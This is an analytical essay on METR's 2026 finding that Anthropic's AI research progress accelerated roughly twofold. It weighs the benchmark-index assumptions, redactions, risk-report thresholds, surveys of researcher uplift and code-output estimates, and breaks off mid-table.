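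*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, lists among METR's caveats that the acceleration on well-specified tasks might not extend to messier work that is harder to define. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. Labs can train models most easily on these tasks, so faster progress would be most likely to appear there first.

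The baseline for METR's estimate is March 2024 to October 2025, as Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz all report, but other accounts give different baselines. Cotra compares the year from October 2025 with the twelve months before it. Chan and Huamani use the pace of a year earlier, but also quote METR's statement that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That statement expresses the same result as the estimate, since at twice the old pace one year brings as much progress as two years did before.

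METR thinks Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If most of that period fell in the twelve months before the change, Cotra's shorter baseline would exaggerate the increase more than METR's longer one.

### How METR got 1.9 from the benchmark scores

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

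The increase is from roughly 15 points a year to 29. The figure of 29 comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong that includes several redrawn versions of METR's graph. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives the earlier rate of roughly 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or the assumptions used to turn benchmark results into an index. One of these assumptions, about how task difficulty is distributed, makes a very large difference.

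For example, suppose one model solves 60 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark and its successor solves 80. If the 20 additional tasks are all about equally hard, a slightly better model might solve all of them. If they range from fairly hard to extremely hard, solving them all would take a much better model. The scores are the same in both cases, so estimating how much the model improved requires an assumption about how hard the tasks are. Recent models get most of their new points on harder tasks than older models did, so changing the assumption can raise or lower the index's estimate of recent progress relative to earlier progress.

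When METR tried other assumptions, its estimate of the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone cannot narrow the range much. Saturation adds to the uncertainty, because as models approach full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks, fewer tasks can distinguish the newest models from each other.

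When METR recalculated the index with models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. The first of its two explanations for the gap is that the Anthropic-only figures understate the company's earlier progress, which makes its later progress look faster. If so, 1.4 is probably more accurate.

The second reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. An index estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of the models that have taken it. If other companies' models score well on a benchmark because their developers prepared them for it, the benchmark will look easier than it is, and the index will understate how much Anthropic's models have improved on it. In that case the 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic. METR's overall judgement of about 2 is closer to what this reading implies, but the public evidence doesn't rule out the first.

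### A faster trend or a single jump

Mythos Preview scored so far above the earlier trend that it could account for much of the acceleration by itself. A company can get a single jump by training a much larger model, for example, and then go back to improving at its old rate, whereas a steeper trend would continue.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. But the unreleased models kept improving quickly after the jump, which makes that view hard to maintain. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

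dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump combined with a smaller change in pace fits quite well. On that account, progress after Mythos Preview has been 1.63 times as fast as before it. dprkay had expected something like this, with a substantial jump followed by moderate acceleration once Anthropic's staff could use the model.

The graph may also have fewer independent data points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same base model, at different stages of later training. If so, a trend through the last few points depends heavily on one or two training runs.

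A pace of 1.63 is still a large acceleration, and it is within the range that would not have surprised METR. The distinction matters more for forecasts than for the present, because anyone who extends a line of 29 points a year through 2027 assumes that jumps as large as the one at Mythos Preview will continue.

### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain.

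METR's figures allow a rough estimate of AI's contribution. On the AECI, Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times its old pace, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR did not publish this number, and the 80% is a guess. The table applies the same share to the other estimates.

| Estimate of the pace | Pace ratio | Pace ratio from AI alone, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase |
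|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | about 1.8 |
| Pace ratios that METR would not find surprising | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| AECI, other assumptions about the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| dprkay's trend after a jump | 1.63 | 1.5 |

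The last column measures AI's contribution against Anthropic's old pace. An overall speedup would compare Anthropic with the same company today without AI. On METR's figures, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one, so the overall speedup is about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). The true figure could be slightly higher, since AI was already helping a little during the baseline period. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the 80%. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the 1.7 would fall to 1.45.

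The published evidence for the 80% is thin. One Anthropic researcher said that some experiments used to go undone because writing the code for each one took a day or two, and that people now test many more of their ideas with AI's help. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up progress. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

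METR also saw the polls behind the informal uplift figure of 12. Staff had voted with emoji reactions in the company's Slack channels, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Dario Amodei made a stronger claim in an essay on 12 September, while METR was still working on its assessment. He said that recent advances were mainly due to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and he called on the industry to slow down. His view agrees with METR's, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because METR's data came from his company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

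METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon. The 80% figure therefore refers mostly to people getting more done with AI rather than to models doing research alone.

METR's account requires AI to have taken over from other causes of faster progress without the pace falling back. This could happen if better training methods gave Anthropic a burst of progress in late 2025, and AI's help then grew as the easy gains from those methods ran out. But the growth in AI's help would have had to match the decline in those gains fairly closely to produce a steady trend on the index. The trend may not have been very steady, since it rests on so few models, so this is more a reason for caution about the 80% figure than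 an objection to it.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that had most informed them. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. In some cases METR could not clearly describe what was missing without revealing it.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report also does not break down acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage of training.

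Of the missing information, the estimates of algorithmic progress would probably help most in working out the speedup, because they would show how fast Anthropic's software is improving without relying on benchmarks. If these estimates had also roughly doubled, the problems with the AECI would matter much less.

Readers can see the AECI trend and how much it depends on METR's assumptions. They have to trust METR on four other points:

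- The evidence beyond the AECI supports a figure of about 2, and not one nearer the 1.4 that METR got with all developers' models.
- Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.
- AI accounts for most of the present increase.
- Nothing METR could foresee will stop the acceleration soon.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Chan and Huamani give computing power and data as examples of what might have limited Anthropic. Forecasters who expect a small speedup most often cite a shortage of experiment compute, so METR's analysis of that shortage would be valuable, but Anthropic redacted it.

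Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. This is probably true to some extent, since METR says the redacted evidence was more informative. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who read the full version might still not know whether the right figure was 1.5 or 2.5.

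Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they were needed to protect commercially sensitive details. METR reported the company's reasons without endorsing them, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

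That trust has some basis, since METR's 2025 trial with developers produced results unfavourable to AI and METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. Mowshowitz would still like Congress to see the unredacted report, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### METR's review of the August Risk Report

METR published a second document on the same day, about the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on automated research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report and found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other complaints, METR said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

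By August, acceleration was central to Anthropic's argument. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that its research had sped up significantly because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was noticeably less sure in a private version it gave to METR. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

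Using figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public report's "less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who had read only the public report could just as easily have imagined 1.3, particularly because Anthropic had said in the spring that it was well short of a doubling. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

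The private figure also suggests that Anthropic already knew roughly what METR would report in November. The company had an estimate close to 2 by August, almost three months before METR could tell the public. During that time, outside forecasters, including Kokotajlo, were making their own estimates without access to Anthropic's.

Anthropic's figure of 1.97 does not independently confirm METR's estimate of 2, because both come from Anthropic's internal data. An indicator of this kind may also measure something different from the growth in benchmark scores. The figure does make the lower end of METR's range look less likely, because Anthropic's own analysts, who had full access to the evidence, had settled on a number near the middle.

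METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra went further the next day, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold and calling METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The claim about the threshold is therefore an interpretation of the public report and of Anthropic's policy, which sets the threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as the plausible cause.

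The threshold applies to the full pace ratio of about 2, even though only about 1.7 of it comes from AI, because the policy treats the cause as a separate condition. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup easily satisfies that condition, and even someone who put AI's share at half would probably have to call AI a plausible cause.

It is less certain that the pace has doubled, partly because METR and the policy use different baselines. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR's covers March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly for part of that period, its fastest sustained rate was higher than METR's baseline and the true ratio is lower. But AI was already helping during that period. If AI sped up progress by an average of 5%, the AECI figure would be 2.0 against a baseline without that help.

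Even careful use of the AECI cannot show whether the ratio is 1.9 or 2.1. But the policy counts the progress Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, and benchmark scores measure models that Anthropic built months ago with weaker AI. If AI's help is still growing, as METR and Anthropic's staff both think, the expected pace is higher than the measured one. That makes Cotra's interpretation more likely right than wrong, though a true pace of 1.4 would leave Anthropic well below the threshold.

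Sceptics have mostly questioned the cause of the acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects that the change in Anthropic's trend is the same gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had a year earlier. METR's account is compatible with this explanation for late 2025 but not for October 2026. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for the difference, so sceptics who haven't seen it have little reason to concede the point.

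In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration affects how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether or not AI caused the acceleration. In an intelligence explosion, AI takes over AI research and progress then keeps accelerating. How likely this is depends partly on how much more research labour better models provide, and partly on how much progress additional research produces. If AI caused the acceleration, better models provide more research labour than Davidson had thought. If it did not, Anthropic made much faster progress without a matching increase in research effort, which suggests that additional research produces more progress than he had thought.

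Davidson also thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of experiment compute would keep extra labour from having much effect, although compute could still become a limit later. The doubling supports this conclusion only if it came from extra labour. In a version published six days later, Davidson added the condition that one takes METR's report at face value. The argument about sceptics also needs part of that condition, since it works for someone who thinks reasoning models doubled Anthropic's pace, but not for someone who thinks the real figure is closer to 1.1 and the rest of the apparent speedup comes from how the index measures difficulty.

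## Whether researchers overstate how much AI helps them

In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated their own uplift at about 4x, while Greenblatt, judging from outside the company, estimated it at about 1.55x. Which estimate is more accurate depends largely on how well people can judge how much AI helps them. The best-known reason to doubt their judgment is a trial from early 2025, in which software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

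### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR and describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do their normal work on open-source projects, which the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The projects were old, had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

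Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI available and 110 without.

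The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The outside experts who made forecasts were further off than the developers, with 34 economists expecting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists expecting 38%.

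The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

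The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in 2026, because the models are long out of date and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could help a lot. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant could accept having been slower with the older models but found it "much much harder to believe now". This developer had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial, fearing they would have to do them without AI.

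The gap between how much developers believed AI helped them and its measured effect is harder to dismiss, because both refer to the same tasks. Part of the gap might still come from a misunderstanding, if some developers based their estimates on all their recent work, including tasks they had kept out of the study.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial), and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. These are speedups of 1.2x and 1.04x, the range that Kokotajlo later used for his low estimate. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

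METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Timing had also become unreliable, because people often worked on something else while an agent ran.

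These problems could hide a large speedup, but probably not a fourfold one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall time saving in the data at 6%. To see how much selection might matter, it then gives extra weight to the kinds of task and developer that gained most, which raises the saving to about 20%. Its author chose values that lean high and does not present 20% as a best guess. Reweighting cannot account for people unlike anyone in the trial, but simple arithmetic gives another limit. If the developers held back a third of their usual work from the trial, and AI could do all of that third instantly, the other two thirds would still take 94% as long as before. All the work together would then take 63% as long, a speedup of 1.6 times.

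That limit applies to open-source developers using the tools of late 2025, and to work they would have done anyway. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sums up the follow-up as evidence of "material acceleration" from newer models, measured with a method that no longer works well.

### Asking about value instead of speed

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three ways, how much more value they produced with AI, meaning whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

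The questions about value were hard to answer too. METR asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's, and also what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should have answered "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers didn't match well.

METR looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of the estimates from two more. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It could not judge the other two.

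METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. The sample as a whole represents technical workers poorly, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### How new work inflates the answer

As Greenblatt pointed out, people can be right about how much time AI saves them and still overstate how much it helps, because AI changes what they work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a pull request takes five. She splits a 40-hour week equally between them and finishes 20 documents and 4 pull requests. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour, so with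 the same split she finishes 20 of each.

Her uplift depends on which week's work she has in mind:

| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could she do her old week's work with AI? | 40 hours ÷ 24 hours | 1.67 |
| How much more valuable is her new week's work? | depends on what the extra pull requests are worth | 2.24 in METR's example |
| How much longer would her new week's work take without AI? | 120 hours ÷ 40 hours | 3 |

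The figure of 2.24 depends on the assumption that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so each additional pull request adds less than the one before. The figure of 3 is accurate as a comparison of hours, but without AI she would never have spent 100 hours on 20 pull requests. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff were making this kind of comparison when they answered the company's surveys.

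The inflation can be much worse. In another of METR's examples, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But the other 36 hours of work were no faster, and the website may be worth very little. Someone whose real gain is tiny could therefore give an answer close to the 4 that Anthropic's staff gave.

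Greenblatt's question avoids this by asking what working speed would make up for losing AI. *My picture of the present in AI* also allows a version in which people multiply their weekly hours instead, with no drop in output per hour. The academic might give up the website for two extra hours of research a week, an uplift of 1.05. Greenblatt's question measures the right thing, but nobody has worked at 1.6 times their own speed, so people have to guess what it would be worth to them.

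Anthropic's March poll covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway. That excludes the academic's website, but not extras within a project, such as a polished page for browsing results.

METR's ordering of the three measures also assumes that people choose their work well. The developers in the 2025 trial could have ignored the AI, but they used it and took longer. If researchers overrate AI in the same way, they may move towards work where it doesn't help, and the gain in value could be smaller than even the old-task figure.

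### The survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report

Staff can also have reasons to understate what AI can do. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the small sample, the choice of answers and the framing.

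The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer, although only the 1% estimate would support a claim that the risk is very low.

Anthropic put the risk level it hoped to rule out in the survey's title, and told staff in the introduction that their answers would be a main input to that decision. A table heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could easily tell which answer the company expected. Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied the most capable model. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

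All of this would make the model look less capable, which shows that a lab's staff won't necessarily overstate AI's abilities on every question, especially when a high answer would create trouble for their employer. But the question was about replacing a researcher, so these faults don't show that the same survey's uplift estimates were too low.

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long each respondent had used the model. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

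### Whether lab staff are better judges

People who take the labs' surveys seriously point out that the labs' staff are more practised at using AI than the developers in METR's study and have better models, some of them unreleased. Lab staff also do different work. A researcher writing a new script for a small experiment has more to gain from AI than a developer who has spent five years on the same million-line codebase.

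These are good reasons to expect a larger gain than METR measured. The 2025 trial offers only mixed evidence on whether practice helps. Just 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others. Nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, though that is very little experience compared with a year of daily use.

None of this makes lab staff better at judging the size of the gain, and they may well be worse at it than METR's developers. Those developers did almost half of their tasks without AI and still misjudged the difference, while many lab researchers no longer do any comparable work by hand. But people are less likely to be wrong about whether AI helps at all when the effect is large, such as when a 20-hour task takes two hours.

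The trial also doesn't show how much to reduce a larger estimate. A commenter on a post by wunan used it to reject Anthropic's earlier survey results outright, which goes too far. The developers in the trial believed that tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long, about 1.5 times what the developers believed. If Anthropic's staff are wrong by the same ratio, their estimated uplift of 4 becomes 2.7. But they could instead be wrong by the same 39 percentage points. An uplift of 4 means that work takes 25% as long as it would without AI, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, an uplift of 1.6. The trial provides no basis for choosing between 2.7, which is still a very large speedup, and 1.6, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate.

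### Whether a constant bias would matter

Kokotajlo argues that a constant bias would do little harm to the trend, but a bias can be constant in more than one way, and the argument leaves open which one applies. The table applies both corrections from the 2025 trial to Anthropic's figures. The last column does not use that trial. It assumes only that staff compare their new work with doing it by hand, as in METR's example of the engineer, and that AI speeds up half of their work.

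| Reported uplift | If the true time is always 1.5 times what people believe | If the true time is always 39 points higher | If people answer about their new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

Uplift rises in every column, so Kokotajlo is right that overstatement alone doesn't account for the trend. The speed of the rise is much less certain. As reported, the gain above 1 doubled about every four months between the March poll and the informal figure of 12 in the autumn. With a constant error of 39 points, it doubled about every eight months. If people were answering about their new work, it doubled every six months or slightly longer.

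The earliest survey is an even weaker starting point. Either correction from the trial turns the survey's 1.25 speedup into a slowdown, so a forecaster who accepts one of them has no gain from which to calculate a doubling time.

Task-shifting also makes the bias grow as AI improves. In METR's example, the engineer's answer about her new work overstates the gain in value by about a fifth when AI speeds up pull requests twofold, and by about 60% when it speeds them up fivefold. People do more of a task when it gets faster, so doing all of it by hand becomes a less realistic comparison.

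Other changes could shrink the bias. More people may have heard of the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers, as METR's staff perhaps did. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate new tools at first, then get used to them and expect more before counting something as a real boost. In either case, true uplift would have risen faster than the surveys suggest.

In its 2026 survey, METR asked the same people about their uplift at three dates. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The gain above 1 rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months. Most respondents had no access to unreleased models, so their uplift may have grown more slowly than it did at Anthropic. They may also overestimate their uplift in early 2025, since the developers in METR's trial believed at the time that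 theirs was similar and were wrong. These results are compatible with Kokotajlo's figure of five months, but also with a much slower rise.

### Better measurements

METR wants companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more realistic view than the people using the tools. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their forecasts with what they later report.

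Respondents might answer more carefully if money were at stake. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay and because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. METR suggests actually taking AI away from some participants for a month, and asking employers how much money they would accept to give it up. At a lab, that would come close to asking Greenblatt's question with money involved.

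Trials could still work with a different design. METR is considering making them shorter and better paid, or choosing the tasks itself so that participants can't withhold any. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop people from avoiding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

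In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, some of which concern oversight rather than speed. Several of the others would reduce the need for self-reports:

- **Time allocation.** Software would classify what is on researchers' screens and record how much time they spend coding, checking AI output or in meetings. This would replace the common guess that coding takes up half of the week, but it raises privacy problems and misses time spent thinking away from the computer.
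- **Compute efficiency.** Companies would measure how much less compute they need each year to reach a given score. This tracks progress itself, though not what caused it.
- **Capital share.** Companies would report computing costs as a share of all research spending. They already have the numbers, but the share also rises when they simply pay for larger training runs.
- **Headcount.** A fall in the number of researchers could be a sign of automation, but the number may stay high or even grow while some essential work still needs people.

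Chan and colleagues would also keep staff surveys, because they are cheap. One sample question is about the percentage speedup on each type of task. The answers would be hard to combine without knowing how much each task is worth, and researchers might leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely because they no longer think of them as their own work. Companies would collect most of these data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the results.

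Kwa also used labs' records of the code their staff merge to estimate uplift without asking anyone's opinion. But better records of output would not show how far to discount the surveys, because that requires asking people how much AI helps them and then measuring it on the same work. As far as METR knows, the 2025 trial is the only study that has done both, and it had 16 developers using models that nobody at a frontier lab would now use.

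## Estimating researcher uplift from code output

Companies can measure code output without asking staff how much AI helps. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. A month later, Kwa used this figure to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's researchers, and got an uplift of about 2.5. This is well below the staff's own estimate of 4 but well above Greenblatt's 1.55.

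### The eightfold figure

Code per contributor was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting snippets for people to paste, and it rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa puts code per contributor at 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

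Anthropic describes the baseline inconsistently, comparing the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2025 in one place and with 2024 in another. Fortune (2026) uses the years before 2025, and Kwa uses 2021 to 2024. Averaging over 2021 to 2024 gives the same ratio as using 2024 alone, because output was flat in those years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so eight times that baseline would be somewhat more than eight times the 2024 level.

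The figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few people who run many agents at once could account for much of the rise. Anthropic also calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The economist Brad DeLong makes the same objection in *Programmer "Productivity"*. He tells an old, possibly apocryphal story in which IBM measured its contribution to joint projects with Microsoft in lines written, while Microsoft took more pride in the code it had refactored, or reorganised without changing what it does.

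### The basic calculation

Economists use production functions to convert amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Kwa has two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI, and each input is measured relative to its pre-AI level. With β at one half, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only the code raises it by a factor of 1.41. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with other work, so that input stays at 1 while code rises to 8. The researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

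Kwa is quite unsure that coding used to take half of the week, and the uplift estimate depends heavily on that share. If coding took a third of the week, the uplift would be the cube root of 8, which is 2. If it took 60%, the uplift would be about 3.5.

The estimate can exceed 2, the limit for a researcher who codes for half her week and keeps the same mix of work, because her mix changes. In a 40-hour week she still spends 20 hours coding and 20 on other things, but she now produces eight times as much code. Her old week's work would take 22.5 hours with AI, a speedup of 1.78 times. Her new week's work would have taken 180 hours without AI, or 4.5 times as long. The estimate of 2.83 lies between the two because it counts the additional code as valuable, but with each addition worth less than the last.

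### Complements and substitutes

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other, at 1. The more general constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows other values. When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are close substitutes, like butter and margarine.

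Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tries several. If coding took half of the time before AI, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way, two equations connect the researcher uplift *U*, the coding uplift *g* and the growth in code *M*:

*U* = (½ *g*^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1)

Setting *M* to 8 and choosing a value for σ determines the other two.

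| Elasticity (σ) | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, the researcher needs to do more non-coding work to make use of her code, so she cuts her coding from 20 hours to about 7 and spends the other 33 on experiments and thinking. To produce eight times the code in 7 hours, she must code over 23 times as fast. In the last row, she codes for 33 hours, so some of the extra code comes from longer hours and she needs to be only 4.8 times as fast.

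METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that the three uplifts are almost the same because two effects cancel. Coding must have sped up more to account for the eightfold rise in code output if coding and other research work are complements than if they are substitutes, but a given coding speedup also adds less to uplift when they are complements.

The effects cancel here because Anthropic's 8-fold growth in code output happens to be close to the factor at which they cancel best, about 7.39 (the square of the mathematical constant *e*). OpenAI's 7.45-fold rise in code per researcher is even closer, and would give an uplift of about 2.7. But if Anthropic's code output doubled again, to 16 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift anywhere from 3.2 to 4.9 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The method will become less precise as AI writes more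 code.

For now, Kwa considers code output a better starting point than coding uplift. If we knew only that people coded eight times as fast, researcher uplift could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of elasticities. Code output narrows the estimate because it also reflects how much time people choose to spend coding.

If code and other work were perfect complements, an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Even instant coding would only free the 20 hours the researcher spends coding, so she could do twice as much other work and would have use for only twice as much code. With an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require people to code about 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

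### When AI helps less with important code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than it speeds up changing the code that runs a large training job. Kwa therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI sped up work on low-stakes code by a factor of 27, it would speed up work on high-stakes code by a factor of 3. Kwa also treats the two kinds of code as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, because extra plotting scripts can't replace a working training system.

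| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
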